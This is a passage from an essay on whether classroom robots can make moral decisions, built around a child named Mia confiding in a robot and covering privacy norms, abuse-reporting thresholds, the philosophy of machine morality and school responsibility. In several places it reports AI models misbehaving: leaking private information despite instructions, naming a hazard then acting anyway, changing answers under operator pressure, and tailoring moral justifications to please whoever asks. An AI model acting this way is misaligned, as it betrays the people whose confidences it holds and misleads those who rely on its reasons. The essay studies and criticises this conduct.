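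Of the five parameters, the type of information has changed, so the proper recipient changes too. Telling Mia's parents could be dangerous if they are protecting the uncle. Telling the class teacher would normally be fine, but not if she were the adult who hit Mia. The robot therefore needs a named person to tell, usually the member of staff responsible for safeguarding, and an alternative in case the complaint concerns that person. Reporting laws put the duty on people, so a disclosure in a robot's log can't protect a child if nobody reads it.

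The school might try to cover the new case by adding a permission:

P₂ = robot(*p*₁) ∧ safeguarding-lead(*p*₂) ∧ harm(*m*)

This would not work. The message has to satisfy *all* the negative norms, and N₁ still blocks it because Mia has not agreed. A robot with these rules would not report the abuse. The school has to write the exception into N₁ itself, so that it covers only confidences that do not concern harm.

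Even then, the robot is permitted to report but not obliged to. An obligation needs a deadline, since a robot that must report "eventually" never violates its norm by waiting another day. The logic of Barth and colleagues dealt with the order of events but not clock time, and DeYoung and colleagues added time limits because the laws contained them. A school could test its finished rules against a list of flows they must allow and a list of flows they must block, as the VACCINE framework suggests. If the first list included "child reports being hit, robot tells safeguarding lead", the test would reveal the mistake with P₂ before any child confided in the robot.

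### False reports and missed ones

The robot will rarely be certain. Mia may have meant that her uncle hits balls at her team's goal, or the microphone may have garbled the sentence. A false report can lead to an investigation, frightening interviews for the child and suspicion of an innocent adult. But if the robot doesn't report real abuse, the child may be left with someone who hurts her, and she may not tell anyone else once she sees that nothing happened.

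Let *p* be the probability that the disclosure is real, *F* the cost of a false report and *M* the cost of a missed one. Reporting has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed report is 20 times as bad as a false one, the robot should report whenever *p* exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A false report does far less harm when the robot tells a trained colleague privately than when it calls the police. If the false report does only a tenth as much harm, the threshold falls to 1/201, or about 0.5%.

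With a threshold as low as 0.5%, the colleague would read about 200 harmless remarks for each real disclosure and might stop reading carefully. But people also make many reports that are never confirmed. According to the US Children's Bureau, child protection agencies looked into the cases of about 3.1 million children in 2022 and identified about 559,000 of them, or 18%, as victims. The other reports were not necessarily false, since agencies often cannot establish what happened.

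These figures support a narrow role for the robot. It should listen, tell Mia that she did nothing wrong by speaking, and fetch the right person, but it should not investigate. Safeguarding training teaches staff to avoid leading questions because they can distort a child's account. A language model that keeps a conversation going with helpful follow-up questions could distort it in the same way.

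### Whether children tell robots such things

A few studies suggest that children will confide in a robot at least as readily as in an adult. In 2011, Cindy Bethel and colleagues had preschool children learn a secret, then had a robot and an adult each encourage them to share it. The children were about as likely to tell the robot as the adult. In 2016, Bethel's group had either a robot or a person interview children aged eight to twelve about bullying. Children interviewed by the robot were more likely to say that fellow pupils had been teased about their looks. The study was exploratory and this was one answer among many, so the difference could be due to chance.

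Nida Itrat Abbasi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge (2022) had a small Nao robot go through wellbeing questionnaires with 28 children aged eight to thirteen. The robot-led questionnaires identified possible problems more often than the children's own online answers or their parents' reports. Some children told the robot things they had not mentioned elsewhere.

If that holds up, it is a good reason to have such a robot, since abuse and bullying often go unreported. It also makes a bad design more harmful, because a robot that attracts disclosures and handles them poorly may take the place of an adult who would have acted. None of these studies tested whether a robot could recognise a disclosure of abuse on its own during a lesson, since researchers chose the questions and examined the answers.

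### Can a language model keep a secret?

A robot that runs on a language model needs to apply norms like N₁ to sentences nobody has labelled in advance. Several groups have tested whether models can do this, using Nissenbaum's theory to build the cases. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) introduced ConfAIde, a set of tests that range from rating how sensitive a fact is to writing a meeting summary without repeating what some participants had said privately. In situations where people would not have revealed private information, GPT-4 revealed it 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%. Instructing the models to protect privacy did not solve the problem.

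Language models have done better at answering questions about privacy than at protecting it. PrivacyLens, a 2024 test by Yijia Shao and colleagues, had models judge whether sharing some piece of information was acceptable, and also had them carry out a task, such as writing a message, in which they might share it. Models that judged correctly often leaked the information in the task. Even when told to be careful, GPT-4 leaked information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%. The robot tests described earlier found a similar gap between naming a hazard and avoiding it.

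Training can help models judge whether a disclosure is appropriate. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on 309 fictional cases generated from the American health privacy rules. On 107 real court cases, these models outperformed models trained in other ways by 8 to 18% at deciding whether a disclosure was lawful. Guangchen Lan and colleagues (2025) used only about 700 artificial examples to train models to reason about contextual integrity before acting, and this also reduced leaks in PrivacyLens.

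Newer models have still had trouble when they must remember a lot about someone, as a classroom robot would. CIMemories, a late 2025 test by Mireshghallah and others, gives a model more than 100 facts about an imaginary user and a series of tasks. Each task requires the model to share some of the facts and makes others inappropriate to share. The worst model revealed up to 69% of the facts it should have withheld. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran the same requests five times, its rate reached 25.1% because it leaked different facts each time. A robot in a class of 25 could have 40 conversations in a day or two.

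Pressure from others makes leaks more likely. In MAGPIE, another 2025 test, several models negotiate with one another while each holds sensitive information. GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of it and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, despite explicit instructions not to. These percentages measure different things and do not form a trend, and developers have since replaced all the models. None of the tests involved a robot or a child. Still, a model that keeps a secret in one conversation may reveal it in a later one.

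Making a robot more cautious doesn't fix this. In CIMemories, models that received privacy warnings tended to share everything or nothing. A robot that shares nothing would keep Mia's confidence about Jon, but it would also protect her uncle by staying silent about him.

### What teachers said in three countries

The focus groups in Sweden, Portugal and the United Kingdom mentioned in the last section discussed such records in detail. Serholt, Barendregt and colleagues held the twelve groups, four in each country, in 2014 and reported the results in *The case of classroom robots* (2017). Participants watched a video about social robots and read a story about a robot called Gwen, which helps twelve-year-old Sandra read a map. Gwen detects that Sandra answers slowly, speaks in a higher voice and sits further back than usual, and offers her an extra lesson.

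Participants pointed out that schools already hold sensitive data and that many British classrooms have security cameras. The detail of the robot's data bothered them, especially the emotional data. A British trainee thought pupils would be "really upset" to learn that the school had stored their emotions. Some participants were happy to leave consent to parents, while others thought parents with little education would sign forms they did not understand. Participants also doubted that a robot could keep up with changes in how children show emotion as they grow.

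Participants disagreed most about whether the robot should report what it noticed. A Swedish teacher thought a student care team could use the data to spot a pupil who had been unwell for some time. Another participant replied that teachers might then start to see the pupil's difficulty as part of the child's character. One trainee asked what the point was of a robot that noticed an agitated pupil and told nobody. Others feared that children would feel betrayed if they knew about the monitoring. Many wanted children to be able to make mistakes without being labelled, and several worried that the police, the government or companies might get hold of the records.

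This disagreement fairly closely matches the two versions of Mia's secret. The trainee's question is hard to answer if an agitated child is in danger, and the fear of betrayal is hard to dismiss if she is only having a bad week. But Gwen's story contained no secret, so the groups did not have to decide when a robot should keep one. They were also discussing an imaginary robot, after a video that ended with clips from two science fiction films, and Serholt and colleagues did not aim to generalise to teachers as a whole. Concern about privacy extends beyond Europe. Johnston's *Privacy considerations of using social robots in education* reports online discussions with 105 people from the United States, the Caribbean, Africa and Australia, in which privacy was the most important theme. The paper also counted chatbots as "social robots".

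### A robot that forgets

Some of Serholt's participants questioned whether a robot needed to store emotional data. One trainee suggested a robot that only reacts to what it sees and has no link to any system that could upload the data. A robot that stores nothing has no records for a hacker, a company or a curious colleague to find, and it cannot later repeat what it heard.

Drobnjak and colleagues describe several ways to come close to this. The robot can process images and sound on board instead of sending them away, delete recordings after a short time, and keep face and emotion recognition off unless somebody turns it on. A light can show when it is recording, and a teacher can put it into a privacy mode for sensitive activities. But processing on board usually requires smaller models, which did worse at recognising physical dangers in the tests described earlier and might also be worse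 at recognising a disclosure.

Forgetting also makes a robot much less useful. Serholt and colleagues note that a robot needs extensive data about individual pupils to adapt its lessons to them and keep them interested over months. A school would soon stop using a robot that had to ask Mia's name every morning and explain fractions from the beginning each time.

A robot that forgets what pupils say could also miss a child in danger. Suppose the chance that a given pupil is in danger at home this week is 1 in 1,000. On Monday Mia says that she doesn't want to go home, and on Thursday she says that her uncle gets angry. Assume that each remark is four times as likely from a child in danger as from one who is safe, and that the remarks are otherwise independent. After one remark, the probability that Mia is in danger is 4/1,003, or 0.4%, which is below the 0.5% threshold for speaking to the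 safeguarding lead. After both, it is 16/1,015, or 1.6%, which is above the threshold. If the robot had forgotten Monday's remark, its estimate on Thursday would still be 0.4%, and it would not speak to the lead.

The school can set a different rule for each type of information instead of having the robot keep everything or nothing. The robot might keep a pupil's progress in fractions until the summer, but discard attention readings within seconds and ordinary confidences at the end of the day. It could pass worrying remarks straight to the safeguarding lead, who already keeps such records and can connect remarks made on different days. The robot would then hold little information that could leak, but it would have to sort each remark correctly on hearing it, because a wrongly discarded remark cannot be recovered.

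Deleting confidences also makes it harder for the school to answer for what the robot did. If Jon's father asks a month later why the teacher checked Jon's exercise book, the school will need a record. A dated note that the robot suggested comparing two pupils' work might be enough, and it need not include Mia's name.

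## Whether moral decisions need feeling and understanding

Suppose Mia's robot heard her whisper, identified the norms of her class, weighed everyone's interests by a rule the school had approved, and told only the right people. Some philosophers and roboticists would still deny that it had made a moral decision, because it felt nothing for Mia or Jon and perhaps did not understand why either of them mattered. If they are right, better microphones and rules alone will never enable a robot to make moral decisions.

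### The argument from biology

The most detailed version of this objection draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who works with neuroscience. In *The Neurobiological Platform for Moral Values* (2015), she holds that human morality depends on four interlocking brain processes: caring, learning local social practices, recognising what others feel and want, and solving problems in a social context. Caring grew out of attachment as mammals extended the drive to look after themselves to their young and other kin, with the help of the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. Mammals feel bad when those they love are in danger and good when they are safe. In humans, the same feelings make approval pleasant and shunning painful, which helps people absorb their group's standards.

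Sharkey offers this account as one reason to doubt that robots will ever have a sense of morality.

1. Human morality depends on caring, and caring depends on the biology of attachment.
2. Robots have no living bodies, so they feel no pain and cannot care about themselves, let alone about others.
3. Robots therefore lack what a sense of morality requires.
4. Nobody can judge fairly whether behaviour is good or bad without a sense of morality.
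5. Robots therefore cannot judge children's behaviour fairly.

The second premise seems right about current robots. Engineers can program a robot to return to its charger when its battery runs low, which looks a little like self-care, but nobody has good evidence that a low battery feels bad to the robot.

The step to the third line is the weak one, because the first premise is only about humans. CARTA's *Braintrust*, a summary of Churchland's 2011 book, calls her theory a "genealogy of morals", which is an account of where morals came from. Many children learn to add on their fingers, but a calculator adds without fingers. To reach the third line, Sharkey must also assume that nothing else could do for a robot what attachment does for a mammal.

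In TechTalks' *Will artificial intelligence have a conscience?* (2020), Churchland says that animals need feelings of reward to learn about their surroundings, but that artificial neural networks may not. She says a network can produce complicated results without "wet stuff" such as proteins and membranes, and nobody knows what else it can do without. She thinks engineers may have to build in something like emotions, and that they may be able to.

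A defender of the argument could reply that caring, whatever its origin, still helps a good teacher today. It keeps her attention on an unhappy child when nobody is checking, and it leads her to look for facts that no rule requires her to find. This is a better argument, but it replaces a claim about biology with the engineering question of whether something else could have the same effects. A designer can give a robot the goal of protecting pupils' wellbeing, but it is uncertain whether that goal would reliably guide the robot in situations nobody foresaw. The robots that named a hazard and then went ahead anyway are a bad sign, though their failure is much weaker evidence about every possible machine than about those robots.

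### Emotion without empathy

In 2016, Bonnie Docherty argued against letting robots decide to kill, partly because they lack both emotion and empathy. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks morality needs emotion but not empathy. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz (2011) defines empathy as feeling an emotion that one believes another person has. A robbery victim may feel vulnerable and desperate, but an onlooker who condemns the robbery feels anger at the robber. The onlooker also condemns a pickpocket's theft that the victim hasn't noticed, even though the victim has no distress to share.

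Prinz also denies that children need empathy to learn right from wrong. A child whose parents punish her for hurting someone feels fear, sadness or shame, and she copies the adults' outrage when others hurt someone. Psychopaths lack empathy and have trouble with moral rules, but the lack of empathy may not be the cause, because they also feel unusually little fear and sadness and so learn less from punishment. High-functioning children with autism seem to learn moral rules, although studies differ on how much empathy they have.

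Prinz thinks empathy often makes people less fair. In one brain-imaging study, white and Chinese participants each responded more strongly to the pain of their own group. In another experiment, people who empathised with one patient let her go ahead of others who had waited longer. Prinz warns that empathy can lead adults to favour sweet children over difficult teenagers who need more help. A teacher might likewise feel more for Mia, who whispers and begs, than for Jon, who is loud. A robot that shared neither child's feelings would avoid that bias, though it could have learned other biases from its training data.

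Malle argues, for a different reason, that robots need less empathy. Empathy helps people balance selfish goals against moral norms, he says, and a robot would have no selfish goals. He adds that it might still have to behave in a caring way to win people's trust. Moor similarly asks why robots could not be "more like angels than we are". But a robot without interests of its own can still serve someone else's, as the companion robot did when its maker updated it to prolong conversations. A human companion might have refused to do this because she felt for the child.

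Empathy also helps people notice what others need. Moor concedes that robots without it would sometimes overlook human needs, and suggests giving them a theory of those needs and a list of behavioural signs to watch for. This could work for common needs, but would probably work less well for a child who shows distress in an unusual way. The speech and face software described earlier also worked less well for children its makers had not planned for.

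Other philosophers have defended empathy against Prinz. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, argues that empathy has a proper role in moral judgement once people regulate their reactions. *Why does empathy matter for morality?* (2019) argues that it matters for people's social preferences and dealings with one another, which Prinz's focus on judgement leaves out. *From ape empathy to human morality?* maintains that children may still need empathy to develop at least some forms of morality. Even if they do, that would not show that robots need it, since robots do not grow up as children do.

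Prinz's own theory is much less favourable to robots than his attack on empathy. He holds that judging an act wrong consists in feeling anger, disgust or contempt towards it. Eggers (2022), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, sets out the reasoning that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgement, and that if they are, moral judgements consist of emotions. On this view, a robot without emotions never judges that Jon did wrong, however reliably it classifies what he did.

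The last premise is open to doubt, because two properties can always occur together without one consisting in the other. A figure with straight sides has three sides if and only if it has three angles, but having three sides does not consist in having three angles. Prinz also mentions rival philosophers, called neosentimentalists, who think that to judge an act wrong is to endorse norms under which anger at it would be warranted, which people can do calmly. On their view, a robot would not have to get angry to judge an act wrong, but it would have to endorse a norm and not merely apply it, and whether a robot could do that is a hard question.

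Concern may matter more to Mia than anger. *Is empathy necessary for morality* (Prinz, 2013) describes concern as worrying about someone's welfare, which is possible without sharing that person's feelings. One can be concerned about a drug user who is enjoying the drug, or even about a plant. Prinz leaves open whether morality requires concern. A robot can detect that Mia is in need and have the goal of helping her, so the remaining disagreement is over whether it must also feel worried.

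### A test of self-doubt

Sharkey asks how a robot that cannot feel guilt or regret could reflect on its actions and change. Keith Miller and colleagues proposed a test in 2016 that requires the change but not the feelings. In her summary, they call a decision ethical only if the machine can reconsider it afterwards and so decide better in future. They name this openness to self-doubt an "elenchus experience", after the method by which Socrates questioned people until they found faults in their own beliefs. The machine needs three capacities:

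- It can sense some aspects of the outside world.
- It has a "function of merit", which scores how acceptable the current situation is.
- It can reprogram itself to do better in future situations.

Winfield's rescuing robot fails the test because it kept no record of past decisions, so it would be no wiser after a failed rescue.

Taken literally, though, the three conditions are too easy to meet. A thermostat meets them all if it measures the temperature, scores the gap from the target and adjusts tomorrow's heating schedule. Presumably the score has to measure something ethical, but even then a machine can learn the wrong lesson. If Mia's robot scored itself by how much copying the teacher heard about, it would learn from this episode to report sooner. A teacher whose pupils had stopped confiding in her might instead conclude that she had cared too much about catching cheats. The word "self-doubt"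 suggests this kind of doubt about one's own measure of success, but the three conditions do not require it.

Whether current learning systems pass therefore depends on how strictly one reads the test. A robot that updated its record of classroom norms with each observation, in the format Sarathy and colleagues proposed, would come close to passing if the test is read literally. But its designers would have decided how much each observation counts, and the robot could not question that. A language model in a robot usually does not retrain itself during use. It can revise an answer when somebody challenges it, and a developer can let it store notes that affect later answers. Larger changes come when the company retrains the model, and most of the doubt behind those changes comes from the company's staff.

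Changing an answer does not always show self-doubt either. The models in Alt's tests that changed their answers under pressure from the persistent operator had received no new information about the danger. A machine that passed the strict version might also be a poor choice for a school, because pupils who can teach a robot bad norms could then change the standards it uses to evaluate itself.

### Whether language models understand moral reasons

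When most of these arguments appeared, no machine could discuss its reasons in ordinary language. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) notes that until recently people expected moral understanding in machines to require a programmed theory, values learned from human choices, or some undiscovered equivalent of a moral upbringing. In its tests, leading language models listed what a good analysis of a moral case should consider, and they covered 83 to 89% of the considerations that people had listed. The paper concludes that earlier studies overstated how badly models reason about morals, but leaves open whether good performance amounts to genuine competence.

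Understanding a reason involves more than listing it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Snoswell and Lazar (2025) divide moral competence into five abilities: identifying the morally relevant features of a situation, weighting them, assigning moral reasons to them, combining these into a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. They object that existing tests rely too much on scenarios that already highlight the relevant features, which leaves out the first ability, and that these tests do not adequately assess the last.

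A model may also give a reason that had nothing to do with its choice. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. All 13 mostly gave justifications from the top two stages, a very different pattern from people's. Some models then chose actions typical of lower stages, which the study calls "moral decoupling". A robot that did this might talk to Jon's father about fairness without explaining what it had done. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that a model that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations. But people also invent respectable reasons for their choices, so decoupling alone does not prove that a model understands nothing.

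Researchers can look for better evidence inside the models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used simple mathematical methods to identify broad moral themes from a model's internal activity, so models seem to represent moral concepts in some form. But a network can contain information that does not influence its answer. To test for that influence, researchers would have to alter the activity and check whether the answer changed as expected. The paper also mentions "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If a robot gave Mia's mother and Jon's father the reasons most likely to please each of them, neither parent would learn why it acted.

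*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more firmly that current language models lack moral competence, if such competence requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others. That seems right, but the conclusion depends heavily on this demanding definition, since no set of good answers could show that a model was concerned about anybody. People can test the narrower question of whether a robot's choices depend on the right facts.

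### Moral agency seen from outside

Some philosophers think we can call a machine a moral agent without settling what goes on inside it. According to Sharkey, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders claimed in 2004 that an artificial agent can count as a moral agent when viewed at the appropriate level of abstraction, which is roughly a choice of which features to include in a description. Moor gives an example borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can describe a word processor by its circuits, by its program, or as if it believed a word was misspelt and wanted to correct it. The three descriptions are consistent, and the last is often the most useful for predicting what will happen. Similarly, people might say that Mia's robot believes Jon copied and wants to keep her trust. Moor adds that they need not think it literally has beliefs or wants.

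John Sullins built on Floridi and Sanders's claim in 2006 and set three conditions for a robot to be a full moral agent.

| Condition | What Sullins requires | Mia's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | No human controls the robot directly | Meets it, unlike Saya, whose operator sat in another room |
| Intentionality | Its behaviour is so complex that people have to explain it by an intention to do good or harm | Probably meets it, if people can explain its silence only as an attempt to protect Mia |
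| Responsibility | People can make sense of its behaviour only by assuming that it has responsibilities to others | Arguably meets it, since it assists a teacher and looks after pupils |

Sullins did not regard the robots of his time as the moral equals of humans. His account has a difficulty because two of its conditions depend on what observers need to explain the robot. Mia's classmates may have to refer to intentions to explain it, while an engineer who can trace the program does not, so the same robot would be a moral agent for the children but not for the engineer. People also judge one another from outside, as Sullins could answer, but they have an additional reason to credit each other with intentions because they have similar bodies and brains.

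Others set stricter conditions. Andreas Matthias thinks a moral agent must be able to dissent, as a soldier can refuse an immoral order. P. C. Hew argues that an agent deserves moral praise only if its rules, and the mechanisms that produce them, do not come entirely from outside humans. Language models refuse some requests, but their developers trained them to. Children also get most of their early rules from adults, so it matters that Hew's condition excludes only agents who get everything from outside humans.

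Peter Asaro proposes a continuum that a robot can move up without anyone having to decide at which point it becomes an agent. A machine that chooses at random is near the bottom, followed by one that applies moral rules, one that learns them and one that evolves its own ethical system. Full moral autonomy would also require such things as consciousness, the ability to feel pain or fear death, and the capacity to evaluate its own moral judgements.

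Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller doubt that there is a fact to discover about whether machines are moral agents. They argued in 2008 that one group of researchers wants to call machines moral agents because this would endorse computer modelling, while another resists because it would distance people from responsibility for what they build. Sharkey finds this account convincing. It may well explain why the dispute persists, although a person's motive for making a claim does not show that the claim is false.

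Moor's defence of future machines is more modest. He wrote in 2006 that we cannot be certain they will lack consciousness, intentionality and free will. This is true, but it is no reason to expect that they will have them. In 2009 he thought full ethical agents were unlikely in the foreseeable future, "if at all". Sharkey predicts that robots are unlikely to become conscious soon, but accepts that this cannot be proved. The two therefore disagree far less about the next few years than about whether the research is worth pursuing.

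### Doing right without being responsible

Susan and Michael Anderson distinguish doing the morally correct thing from being morally responsible for it, which they say implies intentionality and free will. Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?*, a blog post replying to Sharkey, similarly distinguishes good acts from good people. The post points out that a chess computer has no desire to win, but says it would be pedantic to deny that the computer plays chess. Moor uses the same comparison to answer the objection that robots lack consciousness and free will. He thinks the important thing is that the machine gets adequate information and processes it well.

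This distinction resolves several disputes. One person may say that Mia's robot cannot make moral decisions because it has no free will, and another that it can because it chooses what a good teacher would choose. Both may be right, since the first is talking about responsibility and the second about conduct. MedEthEx can likewise recommend the correct treatment for a patient without deserving credit. The distinction also weakens the fourth step of the biological argument, because a robot with no sense of morality might still treat Jon fairly.

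Separating the act from the agent does not settle whether a robot without feeling would choose well. The rules of chess determine who has won, but nothing comparable shows that the robot treated Mia rightly, so people have to examine its reasons. Some acts also depend on the feeling behind them. If the robot reveals Mia's secret by mistake and says "sorry", the word may comfort her, but an apology normally expresses regret, and a robot without regret can only admit the mistake. The missing feeling makes the apology defective, so judging the act separately from the agent does not help. The robot could explain what went wrong and leave the apology to a teacher.

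### Words such as "ethical" and "humane"

Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. The roboticist Noel Sharkey calls words like "ethical" and "humane" "linguistic Trojan horses" when people apply them to machines, because readers who accept the words also assume the human qualities that usually go with them. Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could be more humane in battle than people, for example, implied that robots were capable of kindness and mercy. Miller and colleagues objected to calling Winfield's robot "ethical", particularly after *New Scientist* reported on it. They want to describe machines as simply as possible and assume little about what they can do.

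Amanda Sharkey suggests plainer names, such as "patient reminders" for the Andersons' systems and "military situation adviser" for Arkin's ethical governor. She worries that flattering names could encourage people to give machines decisions that the machines are not competent to make. A school that had bought an "ethical" robot might be more willing to leave it alone with a class.

Conscious Entities says it would be absurd to forbid people to call a robot's behaviour good or bad, but acknowledges that treating machines as human could lead us to treat humans as machines. The chess comparison supports only part of this defence. Saying that a computer plays chess describes its moves, whereas calling a robot "humane" usually also credits it with compassion.

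But plain names can also leave out important facts. "Patient reminder" omits the fact that the Andersons' robot decides how far to intrude on a patient's autonomy. Mia's robot might be described more fully as following a rule, written by the staff last term, to tell the teacher about copying unless a pupil mentioned it in confidence. Parents could read that without imagining that the robot was kind, and they would know to ask the staff about the rule.

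## Whether robots should be given such decisions

Parents who learn that the staff wrote the rule Mia's robot follows may still ask why a robot is applying it. Sharkey describes two responses to the gap between what robots can do and what moral decisions require. People can keep trying to build robots with some ethical ability, or they can keep robots out of roles that need it. She sees benefits in both but thinks limiting the roles is more responsible.

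Her main reason is that in 2017 no machine came close to having all five elements of moral competence on Malle's list. Every system that worked did so only in a narrow domain, and she saw little evidence that this would soon change. Her concern extends well beyond robots that run a class. She thinks a robot also needs moral understanding to decide when to praise a child or, as a bartender, whom to stop serving. She welcomes robots that offer people something they could not otherwise have. EngKey, which let distant English teachers teach in South Korean classrooms, would be an example.

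Wendell Wallach, who favours building moral machines, expects testing to show engineers whether a machine without emotions misses anything morally important. Sharkey replies that developers would rather show a system's strengths, and that its limits are usually obvious without a test. For example, nobody needs to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny for months to find out whether it harms them.

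She is surely right about the nanny, but the limits of newer systems are much less obvious. Hardly anyone could have predicted from a language model's design that it would refuse in text to put a power bank in water, but do it when controlling a robot's grippers. Sun and colleagues found this by testing, mostly in simulation, where nobody could get hurt. Sharkey's point about developers is a good reason to have people other than the developers run the tests.

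The gap has also narrowed since 2017. Robots that run on language models have much of the moral vocabulary on Malle's list and can explain a choice in a suitable tone, even if they do not reliably act on what they say. A school that wants to limit robots' roles therefore has to consider each role separately, and again when the robots change.

### The dispute over moral machines

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins went further than Sharkey in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). They rejected all the reasons researchers usually give for building artificial moral agents, which are machines with some capacity for moral reasoning, and argued that companies should not sell such machines until someone had a better reason. Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan answered them in *Making moral machines* (2021).

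One common argument for giving robots the ability to reason morally is that they will inevitably enter morally charged settings and do harm there without it. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that a machine needs moral reasoning just because people put it in such a setting. A hospital lift, for example, carries dying patients but doesn't need to weigh their interests. They think people want robots to be safe, which engineers can achieve without calling it ethics. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is only part of what matters in a rich social setting. A classroom robot could, for example, keep every child physically safe but still treat one of them unfairly.

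Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also reject public trust as a reason to build moral machines. They think a machine needs only to be reliable, and that trust belongs to the people and institutions behind it. They doubt that lacking emotion would make machines reason better than people, since emotion may be part of judging well. Sharkey accepts that research on building moral machines would improve our understanding of ethics, but researchers can do this without selling the machines.

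These objections are strongest against the general claim that robots need moral reasoning. Formosa and Ryan ask instead what sort of moral machine is appropriate for which setting and purpose, which seems the more useful question for a school. A robot that fetches paint and one that breaks up quarrels need very different abilities, and a school could reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

### A robot already in the room

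A school can limit what it asks a robot to do, but not what children say to it. Suppose Mia's school had bought its robot only to help children practise fractions. Mia could still whisper to it about Jon, and if it continued with the fractions, it would have kept her secret. Sharkey's advice fully works only if the school keeps robots away from children or always has an adult close enough to take over.

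Otherwise, the school can decide on the response in advance. Whenever a pupil confides in its robot, the robot could say, "I can't promise to keep secrets, so please talk to your teacher." The staff would then have made the value judgement before term started, and the robot would need no moral reasoning, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins prefer. This may be good enough for Jon's copying.

But the robot still has to recognise when a child is confiding in it. The same sentence would be a poor response to a child who has just said that her uncle hits her, because it leaves her to find help alone. If the school wants the robot to respond differently to her, it has to give the robot a way to tell the two cases apart. Formosa and Ryan's argument is strongest here, because once a robot is among children, a little more competence can prevent serious harm, even if nobody would have put it there for its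 moral judgement.

### Whether a robot would be fairer than a teacher

People who remember an unfair teacher may hope robots can do more than prevent harm. A robot does not have bad days or hold grudges, so it could apply the same rule to Jon as to a pupil it has never had to reprimand. Whether this would make it fairer than a teacher depends partly on how fair teachers are.

American suspension figures give some cause for concern. In the 2013–14 school year, Black pupils made up 15.5% of those in public schools and about 39% of those suspended, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Black pupils were therefore about three and a half times as likely to be suspended as other pupils. These figures do not show how much of the gap comes from biased teachers, because schools also differ in their rules and in the problems their pupils face.

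Researchers can separate the two with experiments. In 2016 Walter Gilliam and colleagues at Yale showed about 130 preschool teachers and other early educators short videos of four children: a Black boy, a Black girl, a white boy and a white girl. They asked the educators to watch for challenging behaviour and tracked their eye movements. The videos contained no challenging behaviour, but the educators looked longest at the Black boy. The researchers then asked the educators which child had required most of their attention.

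| Child | Share of educators who chose this child |
|---|---|
| Black boy | 42% |
| White boy | 34% |
| White girl | 13% |
| Black girl | 10% |

If the children's race and sex had made no difference, each child should have received about 25%. The difference between boys and girls (76% against 23%) was much larger than the difference between Black and white children (52% against 47%). The figures suggest where teachers look when they expect misbehaviour, but they do not measure how often teachers wrongly accuse anyone, because the educators had to choose a child and the instructions encouraged them to expect trouble.

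Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt (2015) asked teachers to read about a pupil who misbehaved twice, varying only whether his name was common among Black or white Americans. After the first incident, the name made little difference. After the second, teachers who read the name common among Black Americans felt more troubled and recommended harsher discipline. They seem to have been readier to see a pattern in the pupil's behaviour.

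None of this shows that a robot would do better. The speech recognition and language models described earlier have biases of their own. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give teachers and the robot the same test. They could stage scenes in a real classroom with child actors, swap the children between the roles, and count false accusations for each group. Suppose the robot wrongly accused one group in 5% of innocent moments and another in 10%. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the researchers would need about

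(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

innocent moments from each group. One long lesson would supply that many, but moments from the same few children are not independent, so the test would need many children.

Researchers should also test teachers and robots working together, because a fair robot can still produce unfair results. If a robot wrongly flags 25 moments in each of two groups, and the teacher confirms 40% of the flags for one group and 80% for the other, the first group receives 10 undeserved accusations and the second receives 20. The robot's flags may even make her decisions look objective.

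A faulty update could also affect more pupils than a prejudiced teacher does, because it could reach every class that uses the robot. However, if somebody found the fault, the manufacturer could repair it in every class at once, which no one can do with teachers.

### Who answers for the decision

A parent who complains to a classroom robot cannot get a satisfactory answer from it. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that a computer system is a moral entity but not a moral agent, because its actions can have moral consequences but always involve the intentions of people. In her example, as Sharkey recounts it, the people who designed and laid a landmine are responsible for its explosion, even if it explodes long after they have gone. This would still be true if the mine assessed its surroundings before detonating, since people would have developed the rules for its assessment. Johnson holds that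 we can morally judge the device, its designer and its user as a single unit.

Machine learning makes it harder to assign responsibility for what a robot does. In 2004 Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". If a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame them for what they could not foresee or control. But people also take responsibility for things they can only partly predict. Someone who chooses to bring a dog into a playground is responsible if it bites, even if nobody foresaw the bite, and a school makes a similar choice when it puts a learning robot in a classroom.

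There is also the opposite problem of having too many people to blame. In Mia's case, one company built the robot, another trained the language model, the staff wrote the rule about confidences, and the teacher was busy with another group. Each can blame somebody else. The school could prevent much of this by naming, before the robot arrives, one person who must answer complaints and has the authority to switch it off.

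A school cannot hand over its teachers' duty of care to a robot. The law traditionally treats teachers as acting *in loco parentis*, in place of a parent, and English case law requires them to look after pupils as a reasonable parent would. A teacher who fails in this duty can be sued, dismissed or barred from teaching. None of these consequences can apply to a robot, which has no money, job or legal personality, so the duty stays with the school and its staff.

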